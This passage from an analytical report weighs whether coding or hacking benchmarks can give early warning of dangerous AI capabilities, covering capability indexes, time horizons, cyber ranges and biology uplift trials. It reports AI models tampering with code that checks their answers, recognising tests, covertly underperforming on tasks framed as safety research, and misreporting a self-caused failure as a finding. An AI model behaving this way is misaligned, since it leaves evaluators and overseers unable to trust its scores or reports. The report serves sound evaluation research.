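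The second component is much smaller and barely larger than random data would produce. It separates agentic tasks, such as office work and operating a computer, from visual tasks and very hard math. It is called "Claudiness" because the five models that rank highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest are all OpenAI's.

The share of variance held by the first component depends on how many tests are included, so a share of one half does not necessarily mean a weaker common factor than the higher figures published elsewhere. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.5, the first component would hold 60% of the variance with five tests and about 51% with forty. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found a share of 90% across five benchmarks and 19 models. He also cites Ilić and Gignac (2024), who found about 66% across 12 benchmarks and 591 models.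 In tests of human abilities, the share is typically 40 to 60%.

Krakauer also found that the common factor seems to be weakening. He split the models by release date and repeated the analysis on four benchmarks covering general knowledge, school math, competition math and coding. The first component explained 92% of the variance for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for those from April to September 2024, and 64% for those released later, when models trained to reason at length appeared. The newer models seemed to divide along a second dimension, with long chains of reasoning at one end and broad recall at the other.

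The last group contained only four models. With four models, the first component must hold at least a third of the variance whatever the data, and Krakauer says that the sample is too small to confirm a second factor. Saturation could also explain the weakening. By late 2024 the best models scored so high on some of these tests that the remaining differences were small and therefore mostly noise. Still, if the weakening is real, any bellwether chosen from older data would be less reliable, because the domains would be becoming less correlated just as the capabilities became dangerous.

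Epoch describes two possible explanations for why one dimension accounts for so much of the variation in benchmark scores. In the "deep" one, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it gets a model that is better at everything. In the "contingent" one, the abilities are separate and each takes its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want models that do many things. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way. Epoch treats Claudiness as a bit of evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its models did not turn out exceptional at advanced math. It considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence, although training on one kind of task might still generalise to others.

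In the deep world, all domains improve together as general ability rises, so none is a true bellwether. Cyber would cross its threshold before biology only because someone had set the cyber threshold at a lower level of general ability. That order would be dependable, but any good general test would give the same warning. In the contingent world, the order depends on which domains developers choose to fund, so their training budgets would be more informative than benchmark scores.

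### A general capability index

If a common factor is that strong, testers could track it directly instead of choosing a domain. The Epoch Capabilities Index is the most developed attempt to measure such a factor. Epoch AI's *Overview* describes it as a single scale, built from 41 benchmarks, that can be used to compare models released years apart even though individual tests saturate.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives each model a capability, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is:

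expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how sharply scores change around that point. Epoch compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, with slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model at 140 should score 39% on the benchmark with the gentler slope and 25% on the steeper one, and a model at 150 should score 59% and 72% respectively. The steeper benchmark is better at telling apart models near its difficulty, but worse for those far above or below it.

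Epoch estimates capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, using Bayesian methods that give a range of plausible values for each. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included. The estimates don't use release date, developer or computing power. Two models with no benchmarks in common can still get comparable scores if other models share benchmarks with both. The scale's zero point and unit are arbitrary, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

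*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, treats capability as a single number mainly for simplicity, and acknowledges that it isn't really one. A general index could still serve as an alarm for the AI research domain, because automated research should speed up progress overall. In simulated data, Epoch AI could reliably detect a twofold speed-up within two to three months. In the warning-time model above, a twofold speed-up, which shortens the doubling time from four months to two, cut the mean warning to six months, so detection alone would use up a third to a half of it.

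The general index is a poor guide to the risk domains. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that it contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so Epoch had to add 34 to build a separate cyber index. Epoch says that its indexes for math, software engineering and cyber cannot be used to compare long-term trends, because it scales each one to rise at the general index's overall pace. They can show a sudden jump in one domain, or a developer's particular strengths. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on the general index, against 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and set a record of 170 in math. In software engineering it trailed by 164 to 167.

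### Capability without a scale

Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, argues that nobody has shown that steps in an index score measure amounts of ability. A pupil who scores 6 out of 10 on a math test is probably better at math than one who scores 4, but it would be absurd to call the first pupil 50% better. Benchmarks can likewise rank models but not measure the gaps between them, because the ability people care about could rise with test scores along a curve of almost any shape.

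Lewis objects that the equal steps in Epoch's index come from the S-shaped formula, which Epoch chose. The data cannot settle whether another formula would be better, because in the *Rosetta Stone* paper a clipped straight line fitted the scores almost exactly as well as the S-curve. The benchmarks also change along with the models. Lewis calculated that those released from 2024 onward separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as earlier ones, and many of them test the kinds of reasoning that newer models are good at. The index and METR's time horizons both show progress speeding up in 2024, but their agreement may not be the mutual confirmation people take it for. Both measures switched to sharper, harder tests at about the point where the trend bends, which could make steady progress look like a speed-up. Lewis calls the evidence for this far from conclusive.

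Time horizons are measured in real units, but an extra hour of horizon does not seem to represent a fixed amount of ability. On METR's tests, the 50% horizon rose from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for Opus 4.6. If every hour represented the same amount of ability, that one version update would have been a bigger advance than all AI progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis finds it more natural to count doublings, because people take exponentially longer as tasks get harder for them. The warning-time model above also counts doublings, but it assumes that each one moves biology the same distance toward its threshold, which nobody has shown.

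The correlation between changes in scores also depends on the scale. Taking logarithms of the scores on tests A and B shifts the correlation between their yearly changes from −0.98 to +0.36, although the models stay in the same order on both tests. Logarithms are a reasonable choice if proportional growth is what matters. A researcher could therefore choose a scale to show either that hacking and biology advance together or that they don't.

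There doesn't seem to be a full published rebuttal of Lewis's essay. One commenter wrote that basically everyone who works on these metrics agrees with him. Another pointed out that even temperature was hard to put on a proper scale, and that engineers manage with flawed measures by building models from them and constantly checking whether the models predict the outcomes they need. That seems the right test for a bellwether. A cyber score doesn't have to measure amounts of ability if a given score has reliably come before a given danger. But this test requires a track record, and the risk domains have hardly any.

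### Index scores and real work

A strong common factor implies that two models with the same index score should do about equally well on other work. Epoch has tested this on its own staff's work. Models attempted tasks such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and reviewers graded the results by the standards Epoch applies to its employees (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model. The October round covered 11 tasks and six models (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

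GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 were two points apart on the index in Lee's comparison, and both averaged 65%. This is consistent with a common factor, but it is only one pair of models, on tasks from a single organisation.

A high index score still doesn't mean a model can do the work. Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the employee standard in November, including the two at the top of the index.

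Hong and colleagues found that the models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than on open-ended ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about those models' abilities. Spotting such mistakes is a large part of research. The argument that coding can warn of AI research automation assumes that the two skills improve together, but this model was near the top of the coding benchmarks and still lacked judgement that an automated researcher would need.

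### Tests of dangerous capabilities

Most of the benchmarks behind these statistics measure ordinary skills, but *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) also covers hazardous knowledge. It extracts a general capability score from common benchmarks, again using the first principal component, and checks how closely dozens of models' results on safety benchmarks track that score. Many track it closely, and the paper's main concern is that developers could present ordinary progress as progress in safety. One of the safety benchmarks is WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. More capable models tended to answer more of its questions correctly.

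This result suggests that hazardous knowledge rose with general ability, at least in the chat models of 2024. Its use for choosing a bellwether is limited because it doesn't show which rose first, and because WMDP measures only what a model can recall. Agent tasks and uplift trials test more than recall, but they are too few and too expensive to supply the hundreds of scores that a component analysis needs.

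### What a test of leads would need

To find out whether one domain leads another, researchers would need scores in both domains for the same sequence of leading models, dated by when each model first existed, not when it was tested. They would have to put equal effort into elicitation in each domain and replace saturated tests without creating artificial jumps in the scores. They would then check whether changes in hacking scores help predict later changes in biology scores, after accounting for past biology scores and the general trend.

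Even then, the sample would be small. Quarterly readings over two years give seven changes in each domain, and a one-quarter lag leaves six pairs. With six pairs, unrelated series produce a correlation stronger than 0.81, positive or negative, about 5% of the time. A researcher who tried all 20 pairings of a leader and a follower among the five risk domains would expect about one correlation that strong by chance.

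Neither Epoch's studies nor Krakauer's paper includes such a test, and it is unclear whether anyone has run one across the risk domains. A simpler approach would be to set a threshold score on each domain's test in advance and record the date when a model first reaches it. Dates avoid Lewis's objection, because changing the scale of ability changes neither the order in which models reach the thresholds nor the time between them. The result would depend on where the thresholds are set, however, since an easier threshold in cyber would make cyber lead by construction.

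## Repeated tests of coding and hacking

Testing whether a domain is a leading indicator requires a dated record of results, and testers come closest to having one for coding and hacking. METR has measured software ability in models going back to GPT-2, and AISI has a shorter series for hacking. Both report time horizons, which are easy to misread without knowing how testers calculate them.

### From tasks to a time horizon

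METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each is self-contained and has a result that a computer can check. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals, with about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks as quickly as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of their successful times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as a two-hour task. These professionals are new to the project, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. Someone who already knew the code might finish much sooner.

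METR then pairs a model with a scaffold, adjusts the combination on a small practice set, and runs it six times on each task in a separate main set. Reviewers check the runs to see whether the model cheated or ran out of tokens (the chunks of text it reads and writes). The process takes at least one to two weeks.

The next step is to fit an S-shaped curve to the results, much like the one behind Epoch's index, with task length standing in for difficulty:

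success rate = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × doublings))

Here "doublings" is the number of times a task's length would have to double to reach the model's 50% horizon. It is negative for tasks longer than the horizon. The slope averages about 0.6 on METR's tasks, so a model with a two-hour horizon should succeed 65% of the time on a one-hour task and 35% of the time on a four-hour task. It should succeed 80% of the time on a task of about 24 minutes. With this slope, the 80% horizon is always about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

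Finally, METR takes the models that set a new record, plots their horizons against their release dates, and fits a trend. The slope of the trend gives the doubling time.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people do. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so a model may always succeed on some and always fail on others. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

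### What METR has found

METR reported in its original 2025 paper that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and possibly every four months in 2024. AISI later calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's 80% horizons, starting with OpenAI's o1-preview in late 2024.

Individual estimates are much less certain. METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes, and the researcher who wrote the note had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6, which has a horizon of about 12 hours. The top of that interval is more than 12 times the bottom, or about 3.6 doublings, which is more than a year of progress at four months per doubling.

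The trend in METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in the human completion times, which METR treats as exact. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the normal spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The rerun did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

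Doublings may also differ in difficulty. METR's curve assumes that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption and refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were barely harder for the models, but outside that range difficulty rose steadily. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of about an hour in early 2025, so leading models had passed the easy range by then. Anyone who uses growth from before 2025 to judge how much warning a doubling gives is probably relying on a period when doublings were easier.

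METR published new results in November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are "getting harder to measure". The update includes far longer and more open-ended tasks than the original set. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, describes some capabilities as still growing exponentially, but models as weaker at tasks that need judgement.

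### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined whether other kinds of work follow the same pattern as software. It used nine existing benchmarks with public scores and estimated how long people would need for each task. Where only an overall score was available, METR assumed the usual slope of 0.6, which can produce large errors. It also analysed data on Tesla's self-driving software, using a different method.

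| Kind of work | 50% horizon in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, math contests and science questions | 50 to more than 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | About as fast as the group above |
| Self-driving | Not comparable | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful estimate, because longer videos were barely harder | Not estimated |

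The computer-use row is the best example in METR's data of one ability staying a steady distance ahead of another. A fiftyfold gap is about 5.6 doublings, or nearly two years at four months per doubling, and METR also puts computer use about two years behind. In 2025, someone could have used models' coding scores as a starting point for predicting when they would operate computers well. But that lead might not have lasted. The researchers who built one of the computer-use tests traced 75% of failures to inaccurate mouse clicks, so a better clicking tool could have closed much of the gap at once.

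Self-driving improved by about 0.6 doublings a year and coding by about three, so the gap between them grows each year, and a warning based on the gap at any one time will come too early. METR found that progress had not stalled in any domain, and growth looked exponential or faster in all of them.

None of these tests covers dangerous biology. The closest is GPQA, which consists of very hard multiple-choice science questions. Horizons on it were in the same range as for software, but it measures knowledge and reasoning, which may be a poor guide to ability in the laboratory. METR listed a test of questions about laboratory protocols as a possible future experiment. It also expects benchmarks to be easier than real work in the same field, and suspects that researchers tend to build them for subjects where progress is about to happen. That would make other domains seem to keep up with coding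 better than they do.

### The cyber series

AISI estimates a separate horizon for hacking. Its tasks require a model to find and exploit weaknesses in a self-contained target, using skills such as reverse engineering (figuring out how a program works without its source code). AISI timed experts on more than a third of these tasks and used expert estimates for the rest.

Unlike METR's headline figures, AISI's series uses an 80% success rate and limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task to keep results comparable over time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that, under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 should succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

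In November 2025, AISI estimated that the hacking horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, based on progress since late 2024, when models trained to reason at length appeared. Leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI said it was unclear whether these results were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

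The revision matters for a bellwether because a shorter doubling time means less warning. The last column below shows the warning time if the target is three doublings beyond the alarm, as in the earlier model.

| Doubling time | Growth in horizon over a year | Time for three doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (cyber, November 2025 estimate) | 2.8 times | 24 months |
| 4.7 months (cyber, February 2026 estimate) | 5.9 times | 14 months |
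| 4.2 months (software, from METR's data) | 7.2 times | 13 months |

A safety team that planned around the first estimate would have lost ten months of expected warning within one winter. A developer that relies on cyber capability as a warning sign should therefore re-estimate the pace of progress after each major release.

### Whether coding leads hacking

The software and cyber trends are too similar to show a lead. Over a year, software would gain 0.3 of a doubling on cyber, and software's estimated doubling time of 4.2 months lies within AISI's range for cyber. If coding did move first, the evidence would be that cyber reached each level a fixed number of months after software.

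That delay is hard to measure because METR and AISI measure horizons differently. METR gives models enough tokens for their performance to level off, while AISI limits them to 2.5 million. The experts who set the times come from different fields, and a cyber task that takes an expert an hour might be harder for AI than an hour-long programming task. Any of these differences could make the cyber horizon shorter than the software horizon.

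The two series also overlap. METR's "software" tasks include cybersecurity, and many of AISI's hacking tasks require writing code, so a rise in coding skill would raise both scores at once when a new model came out. The simplest reading is that coding and hacking are coincident indicators, driven by the same training. That supports treating them as one candidate, but it doesn't help much with the harder question of whether the pair leads biology, persuasion or AI research.

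### April 2026 as a natural experiment

In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview through a programme to secure widely used software. The company said the model was a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. If capability in one domain jumps, testers can check whether it also jumps in the others, which tells them more about whether the domains move together than years of steady growth in all of them.

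Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) confirmed the jump in cyber capability. Epoch combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into an index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. The April version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend (90% interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). At AISI's doubling rate for cyber, seven months is roughly one and a half doublings.

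The index includes scores from AISI's hacking challenges and simulated networks, so it isn't independent of AISI's findings. It also uses two older benchmarks run by Lyptus Research, which made a separate estimate of cyber time horizons. Any agreement among these measures is therefore partly due to shared results.

Even within cyber, the jump was uneven. Epoch considers it clear for exploit development (turning a known flaw into a working attack). The evidence is mixed for discovering flaws. Serious vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations were 142% above their 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may reflect more searching rather than greater skill. On curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised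 four false alarms. Models might have crossed a threshold for discovering flaws at a different time from one for exploiting them.

METR's data on software tasks can't reliably show whether coding made a jump to match the one in cyber. Adding Mythos Preview to the data shortens the doubling time from 4.2 months to 4.0, a change that looks small next to seven months in cyber. But METR tested an early version of the model, which Epoch found was very close to GPT-5.5 in hacking. METR also warns that its estimates above 16 hours are unreliable, so its test could hardly have measured a large jump anyway.

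For autonomy, the best evidence comes from cyber ranges, which are simulated company networks that a model has to break into in many steps. AISI's two ranges at the time had no defenders, and the model started with a foothold inside. The newer version of Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack called The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, against 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5. It was also the first model to complete the second range, Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. These results show that the model could plan and recover from errors over a long task, which autonomous systems would also need to do. Because the task was hacking, we can't tell from the results whether the model improved in autonomy or in hacking skill.

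Biology is the most important comparison for a bellwether, and the experiment gave no clear result for it. A jump is a departure from a trend, so testers can detect one only if they have scored a series of earlier models on the same tests. A biology index built like Epoch's cyber index, with scores for Mythos Preview and the models before it, would come close to settling whether the April jump was general. If biology had stayed on trend, cyber would look like a domain that can advance faster than others for its own reasons, and a jump in cyber would be weaker evidence of danger in other domains.

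AISI's improved results came from a later version of a model it had already tested, and it notes that notable jumps in capability don't always need a new release. Testers who examine each model only once, before launch, could therefore record a threshold crossing months late or attribute it to the wrong model.

### Why checkable skills improve first

AI models improved early at coding and hacking, probably because a computer can check the results, which lets developers reward success in training. In this method, called reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens whatever led to success. By contrast, it may take years to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

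Checkable results also make these domains easy to measure. METR notes that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes it easy to improve performance on them through reinforcement learning. Coding therefore does well on two of the requirements for a bellwether, measurability and earliness, because its results are checkable. But checkability gives little reason to expect the third, correlation with other capabilities, because training improves the hardest-to-check skills least directly.

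Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan make this objection in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026). They expect AI to keep improving quickly but see a "growing chasm" between its performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. If they are right, rising coding scores become a weaker indicator each year of how well AI does work that calls for judgement.

METR's November results support part of this. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that this didn't surprise him, and that much more work was needed to understand these abilities. These findings cover only how well models do today, so they don't show whether the gap is growing.

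*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) gives more direct evidence of growth. It compares horizons extrapolated from models' scores on Epoch's general index with OpenAI's and Google's own estimates for their staff's use of AI in real research work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted.

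A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if horizons double every four months. If the gap had stayed constant, real work would have trailed the benchmarks by about that long, and coding scores would have been a good early signal of it. Naam finds that the gap is widening, which weakens the case for coding because a lead that keeps lengthening can't be used to predict a date. But the horizons on one side of this comparison are extrapolations, not METR's measurements, so the size of the ratio is uncertain.

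The main question is whether skills trained on checkable problems carry over to problems that are hard to check. Some carry-over seems likely, because debugging a complex system and running an experiment both involve noticing that something has gone wrong and trying again. In Epoch's trial on its own staff's work, models did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones, which suggests that the carry-over is partial. Dangerous tasks also vary in how checkable they are, from breaking into a network, which is checkable, to running a months-long political campaign, which mostly isn't. The objection therefore weakens cyber least as a signal for other technical work, and most as a signal for persuasion or for the less routine parts of AI research.

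### Too few long tasks

Both horizon series are running out of hard tasks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's original set had only 14 tasks that took people one to four hours, the range in which leading models progressed during 2025. METR later expanded the set, but had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more (METR, 2026). By early 2026 even the larger set was "nearly saturated", according to METR's *Progress Report December* (2026). In April, the journalist Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's chart might soon be obsolete.

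AISI has the same problem because only six of its tasks take eight hours or longer, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even under the token limit, and GPT-5.5 completed five. A model that could do 80% of all hacking tasks of that length would have about a 26% chance of completing all six (0.8 to the sixth power). A perfect score is therefore consistent with a horizon close to 12 hours or one many times longer.

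Saturation also makes the results sensitive to choices in the analysis. When METR (2026) corrected an error in its statistical model, recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%, while older models' horizons changed little. A correction like this could determine whether an alarm set at a fixed horizon, such as 16 hours, goes off. Epoch had a related problem with the Mythos jump, because several of the benchmarks that people first used to compare Mythos Preview with GPT-5.5 were close to saturated. The two models looked alike until researchers released harder benchmarks.

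### Token budgets and cheating

A model's score depends heavily on how many tokens it may read and write. AISI's limit of 2.5 million tokens is low. Without it, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate horizons. Once AISI removed the limit, GPT-5.5 solved the one long task it had missed on every attempt. In its cyber ranges, AISI allows up to 100 million tokens, and it expects performance would keep improving beyond that.

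The limit makes models comparable but understates what they can do. Recent models benefit disproportionately from larger budgets, so a fixed limit holds them back most, and the true doubling time may be shorter than 4.7 months. Attackers face no such limit. To detect when a capability arrives, testers would do better to set the budget by what a determined attacker could afford, and to keep the capped series for following the trend.

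Scores can also be too high because models sometimes get credit for a task without doing it, for example by tampering with the code that checks their answers. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's runs detected many cases of cheating. METR flags suspicious runs by software and by hand, and several people then decide whether to change the score.

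In hacking tests, the line between cheating and skill can be unclear. CyberGym, one of the benchmarks in Epoch's index, asks a model to crash a program by using a specific known flaw. Epoch suspects that the instructions don't make clear enough that only that flaw counts. According to Anthropic, leading models crash the program at least 95% of the time when they may use any flaw. A model that crashes the program through a different flaw fails the test, but the program's owner would have just as much reason to worry.

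### Harder ranges

AISI has responded to saturation by building harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes the hardest one. Zero Energy has stronger security than The Last Ones and no planted way in, so a model has to find a route the designers didn't intend. Both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never solved it.

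The test had no active defenders, AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than planned. AISI still sees the result as a rapid advance since April and as support for OpenAI's "Critical" cyber rating of both models. Shanklin (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, reports that AISI had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

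A test that goes from no successes to complete success between one model and the next makes a poor early warning, because it doesn't show the progress leading up to success. AISI's practice of counting how many of the 32 steps in The Last Ones a model completes is more useful. A model that reliably completes 20 steps is closer to a full attack than one that completes 5, even if neither finishes. Testers could set a warning threshold partway through the steps and then measure how much time passed before later models completed the rest.

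Realistic ranges also measure something closer to the harm. A capture-the-flag score is a proxy for several abilities at once, while a range tests whether a model can combine them. AISI plans to add active defenders. But these ranges are expensive to build, and if the best models solve each one within a few months, testers will have to keep replacing the tests they rely on for a continuous record.

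### Models that suspect a test

Scores reflect a model's ability only if the model is trying. According to METR's progress report, AI systems are typically aware when they are being tested and can behave better as a result. A model could also deliberately underperform on a test of ability, so METR has improved its automated checks for this. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in a test of its alignment, meaning whether it behaves as its developers intend. AISI also found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

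A model can suspect that it is being tested without underperforming. The clearest evidence of underperformance comes from OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched coding tasks, describing the work as safety research in some cases and as research on making AI more capable in others. The model completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when it was described as capability research, and it didn't disclose the difference. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap. OpenAI linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts about some of the work, such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. The gap widened during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI couldn't determine why.

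On METR's curve, the success rate would fall from 16% to 10% if tasks became about 0.9 of a doubling longer, which is equivalent to nearly four months of progress. This is only a rough estimate because OpenAI's items aren't METR's tasks, but it is large compared with the leads that a bellwether depends on.

The finding also suggests that coding could appear to lead other capabilities when it doesn't. Models may put less effort into tests of weapons knowledge or attacks on infrastructure than into ordinary programming, because those tests look harmful. If so, their scores in the dangerous domains will fall behind their coding scores even when the underlying abilities have risen together. Testers would then see coding cross its threshold first and expect months of warning, when the other capabilities had already arrived. OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, which guards against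 open refusals but not against a model that accepts the task and does it badly. Repeating OpenAI's experiment in each risk domain, with the same task under an innocent description and an alarming one, would show how large the distortion is.

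## Experiments with people: biology and persuasion

In a hacking test, a model can carry out a whole attack on a simulated network. Testers can't run an equivalent test for a biological weapon or a swayed election, because the harm depends on whether a novice then does the laboratory work or a voter changes their mind. Researchers therefore usually measure the danger in these two domains by comparing people who have an AI system with people who don't.

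### How an uplift trial works

Researchers recruit people similar to the users they worry about and randomly assign them to a group with the AI system or a control group without it. Random assignment makes the groups alike, on average, in skill and motivation, so if their results differ by more than chance would explain, the AI system is the likely cause. The control group keeps ordinary internet access because the experiment is meant to measure what AI adds to the search engines, textbooks and videos already available.

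The researchers also register in advance which outcome will count. Otherwise they could measure twenty outcomes and report the one that came out best.

In persuasion trials, the control group usually chats with a model about something neutral, and another group may talk to a human persuader. Researchers measure changes in opinion or behaviour, such as how much money participants give away.

### Written biology tests

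Written questions cost far less than trials, and models did well on them early. AISI has two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. It gave them to people with PhDs or equivalent experience to set a baseline. The table shows how models progressed on its biology tests.

| Ability | Expert score | When models got there |
|---|---|---|
| Answering open-ended biology questions | 38% | Early 2024 |
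| Working out in writing why an experiment failed | 44% | Mid-2024 |
| Writing a laboratory protocol that could work | None; graders used a ten-point scale | Late 2024 |
| Working out what went wrong from photographs | 42% to 64%, depending on the task | Mid-2025 |

By 2025, the best models scored roughly 61% on the biology questions, compared with 38% for the experts. Models were further behind in cyber. In late 2023 they completed fewer than 9% of AISI's apprentice-level cyber tasks, and the first model to complete any expert-level task appeared in 2025. AISI's record would favour biology over cyber as the bellwether if the only criterion were where models first passed human experts, but the biology tests mostly assess answers, while the cyber tests require the model to carry out the work. In *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, AISI cautions that knowledge alone is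 far from enough to match the help a PhD researcher gives in a laboratory.

Novices also do much better on written tests when they have AI. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had AI models with novices who had only the internet, across several computer-based tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of expert-written questions, novices with AI scored about 28%, against 5% for the control group. Across all the tests, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, and on many of them novices with AI came close to the experts' scores or exceeded them.

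AISI ran a similar comparison with a longer writing task. Non-experts used either AI models or the internet alone to write a protocol for recovering a virus, and the AI group had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible one (95% confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The difference in success rates is smaller than the odds ratio suggests. If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, about 34% of the AI group would have, a little over three times as many. That is still a large effect, and writing a protocol is a skill much closer to the danger than answering questions.

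### The laboratory trial

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether this help carries over to physical work. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with almost no laboratory experience worked alone on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They all had an equipped laboratory and were trained only in safety and in using AI. One of the two groups could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

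The registered outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without AI (6.6%), a difference well within what chance could produce.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the task of growing cells, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group, a difference just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. When the researchers divided the tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Pooling all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.6.

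So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for completion rates of about 19% and 40%, and outside experts also expected more people to finish. At the actual rates, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing.

The trial does make an effect as large as the one in AISI's protocol study unlikely. If AI had multiplied the odds of finishing the core tasks by 4.7, about 25% of the AI group would have finished, or 19 people instead of the four who did. That would be 3.8 times the internet group's rate, which is above the 2.6 upper limit of the trial's 95% confidence interval.

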